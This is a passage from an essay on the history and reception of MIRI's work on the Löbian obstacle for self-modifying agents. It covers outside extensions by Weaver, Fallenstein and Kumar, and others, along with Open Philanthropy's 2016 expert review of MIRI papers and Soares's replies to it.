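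Hibbard admits that a real agent may lack the resources to write out the lists and may have to search for ordinary proofs instead, which seems to bring back most of the problem. A parent that cannot check every case needs a general reason to accept proofs its successor has not yet found. It cannot state that reason if its language cannot express the consistency of the successor's theory. Limits on memory don't clearly avoid Löb's theorem either, since *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* cites a 2016 result by Andrew Critch, a version of the theorem that applies to proofs of limited length.

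Hibbard also doubted that proof was worth pursuing. By 2014 the successful AI systems relied on statistical learning, and he thought that demanding logical certainty would make an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently. He added that this certainty is an illusion, because any proof about the outside world depends on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that the agent's memory is reliable. These are reasons not to work on the problem, and Hibbard does not try to solve it. He was not entirely outside MIRI, since the book's title page lists it as his second affiliation, after the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

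### Weaver's second notion of proof

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, dated 20 December 2013, is by Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis. It counts as an outside extension because the logic is his own, from a 2011 manuscript, and the US National Science Foundation partly funded him. He did have some contact with MIRI, having attended its workshop on logic that month, and he thanks the participants in the paper.

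Weaver begins with a simpler problem than building a successor. A machine may take a certain action once it has established a sentence φ, and it has an assistant that proves theorems in the same theory T. The assistant reports that it has proved φ. As in the notebook problem, the machine knows that φ is provable (□φ) but cannot conclude φ, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line. Letting □φ authorise whatever φ authorises would solve this, but Weaver gives two cases where it is not enough:

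- The machine knows that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all provable, but it needs the single statement "for every n, φ(n)".
- The machine has proved "either φ is true or φ is provable" and doesn't know which.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory could always make the step in the first case. Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic can. Let T be such a theory, and let φ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof in T that 0 = 1". T can show that every φ(n) is provable. If n is not such a code, a finite check proves φ(n), and if n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could always make the step, it would prove that no number codes such a proof, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Weaver credits a version of this short argument to a 1962 paper by the logician Solomon Feferman.

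To get round this, Weaver adds a second notion, assertibility. A sentence φ is assertible, written ■φ, if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Weaver accepts the rule φ → ■φ, reasoning that anyone who has a justification can recognise it as one. He leaves out the converse, ■φ → φ, because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including any that rely on ■φ → φ itself. He also drops the law of excluded middle ("either p or not p") for sentences that contain ■.

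These restrictions keep self-reference from producing a contradiction. For example, a sentence L can be equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then it is not assertible, but by the first rule it is also assertible, so L must be false. In ordinary logic, it would follow that L is assertible, which is a contradiction. Weaver's logic does not allow the step from "L is false" to either "L is assertible" or "L is not assertible".

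Weaver then adds the axiom that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system can show, line by line, that each line of an arbitrary proof of its own is assertible, so it proves □φ → ■φ for every φ, where □ now means provability in the system itself. Löb's theorem allows this because ■φ is weaker than φ.

Under the machine's new rule, ■φ authorises whatever φ authorises. An assistant's report is now enough, because it gives □φ and hence ■φ. The rule also covers the two harder cases. If every φ(n) is provable, every φ(n) is assertible, and one of Weaver's axioms makes "for every n, φ(n)" assertible. If φ is either true or provable, it is assertible either way.

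A machine that acts on ■φ would be dangerous if the system could prove ■φ for a false φ. Weaver proves that this can't happen for sentences of arithmetic, as long as the arithmetical axioms he starts from are true. Consistency is not enough. If one starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

All this works when one agent thinks and another acts, but MIRI's problem was about a successor that acts for itself, which Weaver concedes is much harder. One option is to use the second agent only as a theorem-proving assistant, which for a self-modifying machine might mean protecting part of its code from changes. To let the second agent act, Weaver uses a device he calls nonstandard. He introduces unspecified numbers κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, each greater by one than the next. The first agent may take an action if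 it proves that the action leads to the goal under κ1 layers of assertibility ("it is assertible that it is assertible that..."). The second agent needs κ2 layers, and so on. The first agent knows that the second will have a proof with κ2 layers for anything it does. Moving from "provable" to "assertible" adds one layer, which makes κ1, so the first agent may activate the second.

The κs cannot be ordinary whole numbers, because a sequence that keeps falling by one reaches zero. The axioms are consistent, since any finite number of them can be true together, but all of them can be true only if the κs are infinitely large. Weaver finds a similar "nonstandard flavor" in both constructions of the 2013 paper and thinks it is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. His construction also seems open to the procrastination paradox. The first agent has to know only that the second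 will do something, and activating a third agent counts, so the chain could go on forever without any of them pursuing the goal.

### A working reflection principle in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper went furthest towards working software. Ramana Kumar was at the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory and specialised in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). But *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the work, calls him a MIRI research associate, and Fallenstein was on MIRI's staff. Their paper shows that MIRI could interest a specialist from another field, but it does not count as an extension of the work from outside MIRI.

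MIRI says the reason for the project was a worry that people who worked only on the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. Kumar and other colleagues had already described the logic of HOL inside HOL itself and proved that whatever this inner copy can prove is true in every model of it. A self-replacing system must also get from "the sentence that represents φ is true in a model" to φ itself.

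Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that automates this step. Given a sentence, it builds the counterpart in the inner copy and proves that the two have the same meaning in one specially constructed model. It starts with the smallest parts of the sentence and proves that each part matches before combining them. The program is about 1,800 lines long, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof. Assuming a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, the software can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for almost any φ. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because "provable" here means provable without the assumption about the cardinal.

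Some of the difficulties had not shown up in the theory. According to MIRI, the worst came from a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to objects of many types. The special model has to be inside some type, and the sentence φ must not mention that type. Using the principle twice in the obvious way makes φ mention it, and the software then requires the assumption that the type is smaller than itself. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this by using the counted supply of cardinals that model polymorphism requires, and they also implemented that version.

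Fallenstein and Kumar did not build an agent or the self-replacing operating system that they use as an example. In their software, "version v is safe for t updates" can be any statement about the two numbers, and their example is "v is not equal to t + 1". They left a self-modifying system to future work, along with a version of HOL that could replace its own proof checker. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, could already replace its checker, but only given a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one can. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to allow a more powerful checker, provided someone proved that its theorems were true.

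The next step was to build toy agents inside HOL. The grant page *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety research, lists a recommended $36,750 for Kumar's project. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) presented the project under the same title at a conference in Asilomar, California. In their slides, they called proofs about AI systems premature because nobody could yet specify what the systems should do, but said formal methods could already help with reflective reasoning. By then Kumar worked at an Australian research organisation and used a MIRI e-mail address. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile sent the 2015 paper, among others, to outside experts for review.

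### The obstacle in logics of knowledge and belief

Seth Ahrenbach, who gives no institution, posted *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* in August 2024. The paper looks unfinished and still has a placeholder for a second author. Its references give access dates from summer 2019, so much of it was probably written five years before it was posted. Ahrenbach treats MIRI's work as a recent instance of a problem he traces mainly to the logician Raymond Smullyan, who wrote in 1986 about reasoners who form beliefs about their own beliefs.

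The logics he examines have an operator K for "the agent knows that" or B for "the agent believes that". These operators often obey the same three conditions as the provability predicate. The agent knows every theorem, it knows what follows from things it knows, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. Löb's theorem therefore applies to them too if the language allows self-referential sentences, and Ahrenbach finds that four well-known systems then fail:

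- S5, the usual logic of knowledge, has the axiom Kφ → φ, since nobody can know a falsehood. This has the same form as the soundness schema, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows every sentence, true or false.
- S4, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, drops S5's assumption that agents always know what they don't know. It keeps Kφ → φ and the three conditions, so it fails in the same way.
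- KD45, the usual logic of belief, allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones. The axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction is one instance of the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem the agent then believes a contradiction.
- A combined logic of knowledge and belief by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann fails for both operators.

One could object that these logics do not contain such self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that a logic for human-like agents should include them, because people can think about them. He adds that game theorists already use self-reference when they define common knowledge as "φ, and everybody knows this sentence". This example supports him less than it seems to, because the common-knowledge sentence says only that people know it, whereas the sentence in Löb's proof says that something follows if it is known. S5 with common knowledge added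 is consistent. The failures are therefore a serious problem for modeling agents that reason about arbitrary sentences, but they don't affect most existing uses of these logics.

Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics. In both, whatever an agent knows is still true, agents believe whatever they know, and they never believe contradictions. Neither logic assumes that an agent that knows or believes something also knows or believes that it does. Instead, the stronger logic assumes that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker logic assumes only that such an agent does not know that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem can't be derived in either logic because one of the conditions it requires is missing.

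Blocking Löb's theorem is not enough to make the logics consistent. They keep Kφ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and these two principles lead to a contradiction, without Löb's theorem, when applied to a sentence M equivalent to "the agent does not know M".

1. If the agent knows M, then M is true, so the agent does not know M. Therefore the agent does not know M.
2. That is exactly what M says, so M is a theorem.
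3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows M, which contradicts line 1.

The philosopher Richard Montague published essentially this argument in 1963. It means that both of Ahrenbach's logics become inconsistent once they contain the sentences he designed them to handle. Ahrenbach's diagnosis of S5 and S4 is still right, though it follows more quickly from Montague's argument. But the logics do not solve the problem, and they do not cover how an agent should choose a successor.

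### How far anyone built on the outside work

By a strict count, outsiders produced two extensions in eleven years. Neither gave a satisfying answer to MIRI's original question about successors, and Ahrenbach does not cite Weaver. A full citation index might well turn up more work, including some that cites Weaver's paper but not MIRI's. In the papers in this record, though, no outsider improves on another's work.

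The limited follow-up came from MIRI's own circle. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* described how an assertibility logic handles the liar sentence and urged somebody "working on the real math" to look at it. Demski did take up Weaver's proposal in his 2015 workshop write-up, and Fallenstein and Kumar continued their own project.

A related question reappeared in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which is about procedures that estimate quantities from informal arguments and revise the estimates when better arguments arrive. The question is whether such a procedure could trust itself, in the sense that learning that a good argument exists would be enough to change its estimate. The paper suggests that Löb's theorem may not prevent this. Paul Christiano, who had contributed to the original tiling results, was a co-author.

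Researchers outside MIRI did extend another of its results involving Löb's theorem, that programs able to read each other's code can use the theorem to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, features this result prominently.

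## What outside experts said when asked to read the papers

Outsiders may have rarely extended the work because few qualified people read it, or because those who did were not persuaded. The closest thing to a test is a 2016 review, in which Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) asked academics and its own advisers to study recent MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. Only one of the papers was about reflective reasoning. The reviews of the others are indirect evidence, because they show how experts reacted to MIRI's style of research but not to its work on successor agents.

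### How the review worked

MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in HOL. The other four were about logical uncertainty: Vadim Kosoy's unfinished draft "Optimal Predictors", the papers "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", and an unpublished result called logical induction.

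Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured papers by newer staff, rather than MIRI's best work of all time, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, who was now one of its technical advisers. As a result, nobody reviewed the 2013 draft that introduced the Löbian obstacle.

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Logical induction had no external review because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research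 agenda, and the advisers and grant staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, wanted the academics to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoners that cannot work out everything their knowledge implies. He left the papers' relevance to AI risk to the advisers. The academics' opinions are therefore evidence about the papers as computer science, but little evidence of whether the academics would have found the safety argument convincing.

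Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine anonymous reviews, five by external reviewers and four by advisers. They cover the HOL paper, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence".

### The reception of the HOL paper

Open Philanthropy found only one external reviewer for the HOL paper, because so few people had the right background. The reviewer admired the paper and knew of no earlier system in a general-purpose proof assistant that could reason about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any depth, provided one assumes enough large cardinals. Specialists already knew that such a system needs some kind of levels, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for this in another proof assistant, Coq. The reviewer thought the paper's advance was its connection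 to self-updating software and its working implementation.

The reviewer also noted that the work lacked a case study, which Fallenstein and Kumar had left to future work, and an executable proof checker inside HOL. They had defined in HOL what counts as a proof, but had apparently not written a program there that takes a proof and checks it. An operating system would need such a program before it could accept an update because of a proof. The reviewer thought the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to predict, and recommended a follow-on project that focused on one particular piece of software and had clear benefits for expert developers who had never used a proof assistant.

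The reviewer estimated that roughly 20 people in the world had the background to begin a project like this immediately. The work required mathematical logic and software skills, each at a level that was already rare. Universities could train a few more such people each year, but mostly taught more fashionable subjects. Someone with the right background could probably finish the implementation in well under a year, although planning it took some conceptual leaps.

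This is one person's guess about building reflection into a proof assistant. More people could presumably work on the Löbian obstacle with pencil and paper. Still, a good reception was not enough to produce outside work. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and had no concerns about others building on it, but the follow-on project stayed with Kumar.

Soares (2016), by then MIRI's executive director, reported in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that this project was going slowly because HOL itself needed development. He agreed with the reviewer about the gaps. He added that MIRI also hoped the project would encourage program verification researchers to make tools for self-modifying systems, which he did not expect them to do by default. None of the outside extensions found so far came from that community.

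### Doubts about relevance, and Soares's replies

The two advisers who reviewed the HOL paper also thought well of its technical quality, though both said they were poorly qualified to judge it. One called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. But the advisers doubted whether the problem would ever matter.

One adviser thought the obstacle was probably not an issue for an agent that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use. This adviser had analysed the question in some detail and agreed with an essay by Christiano on it. The adviser also expected that developers would not understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them, and would have to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were. The other adviser expected future agents to rely on heuristics, using logic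 where it helped, and doubted that a foundational problem in logic was very relevant to them.

Soares partly agreed, writing that practical advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". But he repeated MIRI's defence that logic was the best tool available. Logic gave researchers an exact way to write down claims such as "this program outputs 7", and MIRI's research on logical uncertainty was an attempt to make better tools.

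He rejected the argument from heuristics. He argued that a heuristic approximates a more exact way of reasoning, and if the exact version would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He noted that diagonalization, the self-referential construction behind Gödel's and Löb's theorems, also arises in systems that aren't based on logic, so anyone designing heuristics that reason about themselves should want to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable.

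The weakness of this reply is that Soares also agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably not have an analogous problem, pointing out that people more or less manage to trust themselves. If he was right, a heuristic reasoner might be approximating a method that works. There would still be good reason to find out how that method works, as MIRI was trying to do, but that would mean studying probabilistic self-trust. A researcher who accepted Soares's whole position could reasonably have ignored the waterfalls and model polymorphism.

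The adviser who expected heuristic agents also thought there were easier ways around the obstacle, even for an agent that relied on proofs. Designers could add enough soundness axioms to cover any finite number of generations, as in the stack of theories that runs out. Or they could build the agent in modules and let it improve some of them as long as each kept certain fairly weak properties.

Soares answered that a finite amount of self-trust misses the point, because MIRI did not have an arithmetical agent that would be ready to run once someone picked a big number. MIRI's method was to imagine designing a safe AI with practically unlimited computing power, perhaps a computer the size of Jupiter, and to look for obstacles that would remain even then. In his view, the failure of self-trust was a symptom of something wrong with the best existing models of abstract reasoning. The symptom was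 often easy to treat, but MIRI wanted to use it to find the cause.

About modules, he said only that MIRI had tried the idea and quickly found that it did not help. That seems too strong as a general statement, because Fallenstein and Kumar have a simple solution for updates that don't change the replacement mechanism, and an engineer might be content to forbid all other updates.

As in 2015, an outsider would not have learned what a satisfactory solution had to do. Soares admitted that choosing which unresolved question to pursue depends on mathematical intuition, which is very difficult to pass on.

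The adviser who had analysed probabilistic reasoners distinguished two readings of the obstacle. On the narrow reading, it concerns agents that need proofs, and the adviser considered the HOL paper a promising approach to a problem that can be avoided. On the broad reading, AI systems will have to help build other AI systems, which involves tricky reasoning, but the adviser did not believe the paper was a productive step. MIRI's argument depended on the broad problem being important and the narrow one being a good way to start on it, and the adviser doubted the second claim.

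Even so, this adviser rated the work about as promising as other AI safety research they had seen proposed. They found its assumptions moderately less plausible than those behind some other work, but thought the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions were granted. They added that anyone who thought the answer was obvious had probably not engaged with the argument in MIRI's favour. The other adviser rated the work less promising than usual.

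Soares attributed most of the remaining disagreement with the advisers to two other beliefs. Compared with them, he thought it would be harder to make smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he was more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. Neither belief is about logic, so a mathematician could accept every theorem in the tiling papers and still have no particular reason to work on tiling agents.

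### The reviews of the other papers

"Inductive Coherence", by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. No computer program can give every statement of arithmetic a probability that respects all the logical relations between statements. The paper instead describes a program that takes a statement and a number n, and whose answers converge to such probabilities as n grows. The program must also behave well on certain sequences of statements, such as those in which each implies the next.

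One external reviewer, working on a related subject, saw no reason why these were the right requirements. The program is a strange model of a reasoner who is short of time, because it takes time doubly exponential in n, and someone who has to stop early cannot tell how far the current answer is from the final one. The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area but had much the same reaction to the motivation of two or three other MIRI papers they had looked at quickly. A second external reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new program gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, and explained that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, since the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

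"Asymptotic Convergence", by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about a forecaster who predicts the results of longer and longer computations and so waits longer and longer to learn the answers. The forecaster tries to do nearly as well as the best of a collection of experts, which is impossible in general. If the result of computation n arrives only after about exp(n) steps, then by time T the forecaster has seen only about log T results, too few to show which expert to follow. The paper therefore assumes that one expert always makes the best possible prediction from the available evidence, and gives an algorithm whose predictions eventually become as good as that expert's.

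The external reviewers were unimpressed. One thought that any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found errors in the paper's proof. One error was applying an inequality that holds for a fixed threshold to a threshold that depended on chance. Soares conceded that the proof was lax, and Taylor published clarifications.

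The same reviewer listed many existing papers on learning from delayed feedback and asked why MIRI had not tried the simplest standard method, which averages the experts' predictions and gives less weight to those that have done badly. Soares replied that one of the paper's examples was constructed to defeat that method. In the example, a single fair coin flip determines every outcome in a batch, the batches keep getting longer, and the forecaster sees the results only when the batch is over. After one long batch of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has by far the best record. The standard method then predicts heads with great confidence, although the next batch depends on a new flip of a fair coin.

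This exchange is some evidence that the unfamiliar problem statement was a barrier. A specialist read the paper as a poor contribution to their own field, and missed or was not convinced by its reason for departing from that field's methods. Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be because the paper's authors "aren't natives to this subfield". He also wrote that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit computer science's established methods, since it expected to make more difference there. Choosing such questions also makes it harder to get computer scientists to join in.

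The advisers' published reviews of these two papers were not much more favorable. One adviser objected that "Inductive Coherence" guarantees only what a reasoner will do eventually, and that a system that fails to spot a pattern can still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. The adviser would have preferred research on faults in real learning systems, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method of training a system by reward. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are, a fault researchers had recently corrected. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

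### The overall verdict

Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It called the reviews of "Optimal Predictors" very mixed. Summarizing the advisers' discussion, it compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers felt that a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

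The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought a solution could be beneficial but would be hard to reach. The advisers largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy held its overall view of the agenda's relevance tentatively and reported that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

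Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought that much of the value lay in stating a problem precisely for the first time, after which the solution may not be hard, and that progress comes faster in an established field than in a new one. He knew several MIRI staff personally, but he remained unconvinced that MIRI's agenda was what AI safety needed, and he suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining the foundations of its work.

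His first point fairly describes what MIRI was trying to do. However, the reviewers judged more than the difficulty of the theorems. The main complaint about "Inductive Coherence" was that its definitions did not fit the problem that motivated them, which is a criticism of how MIRI had stated the problem.

Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post that no work in AI safety yet had universally recognised value, and that good research can take years to gain such recognition. She may be right, but then outsiders would struggle to tell good early work from a dead end.

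### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Beckstead his probabilities for how the external reviewers would respond to each paper. He warned that he had not thought about them very hard.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favourable review |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
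| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two mostly negative reviews |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |

In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews generally negative and mostly in line with these predictions. That summary is fair for the papers on logical uncertainty, although Soares had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He was too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He expected most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible. The external reviewer understood it, explained why Gödel's theorems did not rule it out, and wanted to see more. A single review can't show that 10% was a bad estimate, but it shows that a specialist could appreciate the work on reflection without long conversations with MIRI.

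Yudkowsky expected technical reviews to miss the point, and he explained why in comments that Soares excerpts. He wrote that a complicated MIRI result is a sign that its researchers are still struggling with a confusing subject. He expected the techniques that eventually help to have cores so simple that a reviewer would feel they could have thought of them. He also expected simple ideas to do more than difficult proofs to win over future graduate students.

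MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a cool reception is weak evidence about the quality of the research and better evidence about why outsiders stayed away. Researchers who came across the papers on their own would have had even less discussion with MIRI than the reviewers did, and could have stopped reading.

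The reviewers' forecasts may also be unreliable, because they were asked to judge each paper separately and had little chance of seeing what could come from combining them. One reviewer did not expect "Asymptotic Convergence" to lead to significant future work. According to Soares, neither that paper nor "Inductive Coherence" was very compelling alone, and the interesting part was how badly their methods combined. One method respects logical relations between statements, the other learns from statistical patterns, and the attempt to do both at once led to logical induction.

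### The grant and MIRI's reputation

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted a variety of approaches to AI safety, and thought MIRI deserved credit for describing the problem early. Part of the grant was meant to recognise the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

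One of Open Philanthropy's reservations was unrelated to the mathematics but may help explain the lack of outside work. It believed that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It gave no examples, and its claim was about AI safety in general. By late 2016, as Cotton-Barratt observed, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were building safety teams and Berkeley had a new research centre, so the association was not keeping everyone away. It may have discouraged work on the Löbian obstacle more than on other subjects, because that problem was so closely identified with MIRI.

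Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI much more money, but this is not evidence that experts had come to favour the work on successors. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, and Dewey published his own doubts that year. In February 2019 it granted a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019).

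## Did the required logic keep people out?

The specialist who reviewed the HOL paper thought that only about 20 people could have started on that project immediately. This suggests that outsiders may have done so little with the Löbian obstacle because hardly anyone in AI knew the logic. The research draws on provability logic, which concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs; model theory, which studies the structures in which a theory's axioms are true; and results about theories of different strengths. Few AI researchers learn any of this, and a career training neural networks doesn't require it.

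If the required logic was the main barrier, people who already knew it should have taken up the problem more readily than others. Other problems that need the same logic should have attracted about as little outside work. And outsiders should have worked on the problem more once AI systems could write difficult proofs for them.

### What a newcomer has to learn

Readers need very little background to follow the obstacle itself. Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, which MIRI released in March 2015, assumes only that they have written some proofs and computer programs. It begins with self-reference and Löb's theorem, moves directly to the obstacle, and only later gives short courses in model theory and provability logic.

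Readers' questions about these notes give some idea of where newcomers got stuck. One reader spent 15 minutes on the remark that if mathematics could prove its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction. The missing step was that "not A" is equivalent to "if A, then something false", which puts the statement of consistency in the form that Löb's theorem requires. Another reader suggested that the parent need only prove that if it is reliable, so is its successor. LaVictoire answered that a system that assumes its own consistency is inconsistent. A third reader replied that the assumption could go into the test for acting instead, so that the agent acts when it proves "if I am consistent, this is good". That version seemed to avoid the inconsistency, but it did not allow the successor to be any stronger. So interested readers could find a plausible repair and its limits in a short exchange.

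Readers also asked why anyone would expect an AI to reason by deduction, or why an AI should correspond to a formal system at all. These questions had nothing to do with the difficulty of the logic. LaVictoire conceded that the notes needed more motivation on this point, and said that researchers studied formal systems first because they were easier to prove theorems about.

A reader needs more background to follow the attempted solutions. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a reading list that MIRI has updated only lightly since 2015, and in comments on an earlier version, *MIRI research guide*, recommends roughly the following:

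- For general background, 18 chapters of a set theory textbook, four on computability and logic, and five on probability.
- First-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", which most of MIRI's models of self-modifying agents use.
- The first two or so chapters of a model theory textbook. This is where nonstandard models come in, which a reader needs in order to see what is wrong with the waterfall.
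- Recursive ordinals, from a survey by the logician Torkel Franzén, as context for the results about sequences of theories.

Soares lists provability logic under decision theory, not among the prerequisites for work on successors, because MIRI used it to study programs that reason about each other. Work on tiling agents requires Löb's theorem and the three conditions on □, but little of the theory logicians have built on them. Soares also admitted that the model theory textbook MIRI had once recommended was "rather brutal", and said an introductory logic book taught the necessary part more easily.

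Learning the required logic takes real work for someone trained in machine learning, but a mathematics graduate could probably cover it in a few months. In 2019 MIRI published advice from its researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so.

Textbooks are less help to someone who wants to improve on a solution. Soares points to several further reports, including one that describes an unsatisfactory property of parametric polymorphism and another that gives a "hackish" system without it. He warns that most of these reports do not explain their motivations well and that nobody had yet put them into context. He says the fastest way for newcomers to contribute is to solve an open problem from MIRI's research forum, but that posts there can be opaque because the forum is mainly for researchers who already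 share the background to discuss unfinished results. The other way in was a MIRI workshop, and these were often far apart. A logician who knew everything in the textbooks would therefore still have needed help from people at MIRI, and Soares mentioned in the comments that there were only three of them.

Soares did not think newcomers needed to know much about modern AI. He compared MIRI's work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess, which did not rely on the chess programs of the day. A programmer who was trying to write a general AI in his spare time followed MIRI's research but found it "absolutely without value and irrelevant to me". His objection, which did not depend on the logic being difficult, was that theory developed in ignorance of real systems would not survive the simplifications that every real system makes.

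### Logicians who already had the background

Proof theorists have studied sequences of theories like T0, T1 and T2 since the 1930s, when Alan Turing began this research. Solomon Feferman took it much further in 1962. They asked how much more one can prove by repeatedly adding a statement that the theory so far is consistent or sound. Logicians call the soundness schema a reflection principle, and the version with free variables uniform reflection. A specialist in this subject could have understood the Löbian obstacle without any preparation.

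Philosophers of mathematics have asked a related question: what else must someone accept if they accept a theory? A person who accepts Peano arithmetic would be in an odd position if they doubted that its theorems were true. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) treats this with axioms. For each theory T, the collection I(T) contains the statements to which accepting T commits a person. Roughly, two principles govern it:

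- Invariance: commitments do not depend on how one presents a theory. If simple arithmetic can verify that everything in one theory is also in another, the commitments carry over.
- Reflection: if simple arithmetic can verify that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then I(T) contains "for every n, φ(n)".

These principles give the soundness schema. For any sentence φ and each particular number n, T proves the statement "if n is the code of a proof of φ in T, then φ". If n does code such a proof, T proves φ, and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. Adding all these statements to T as axioms therefore doesn't change what T proves, so by invariance it adds no commitments. The reflection principle then gives the general statement that if any number codes a proof of φ in T, φ is true. The same argument works with free variables, so anyone who accepts T is committed at least to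 uniform reflection for T.

Weaver showed that no consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic can always move from proving every separate case to proving the general statement. A person who accepts a theory T can make this move because they are not confined to proofs in T. So philosophers and MIRI were both interested in the gap between what a theory proves and what its users believe about it, but they needed different things from an answer. A philosopher can say that accepting T commits us to a stronger theory, and that accepting that theory commits us to a still stronger one. An agent can't use this to approve a successor that uses the same theory it does. If the agent adopts the stronger theory, it has the same difficulty with any successor that also uses the stronger theory.

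Weaver is the clearest case of someone from mathematical logic who took up MIRI's problem. The search found seven works that cite the 2013 draft, none of them from the literature on implicit commitment. This is weak evidence that logicians were uninterested, since the search missed most journals and many logicians may never have heard of tiling agents. But it does count against the idea that anyone who knew the logic would naturally have worked on the problem.

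Some AI researchers have had the necessary skills and some knowledge of the problem. Moser and colleagues, whose proof relies on self-reference, could probably have followed the tiling papers, but they worked on a different question.

### The same theorem in the prisoner's dilemma

MIRI and its collaborators used Löb's theorem for another purpose at about the same time. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that read each other's source code before they play. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction for a single game is that both defect.

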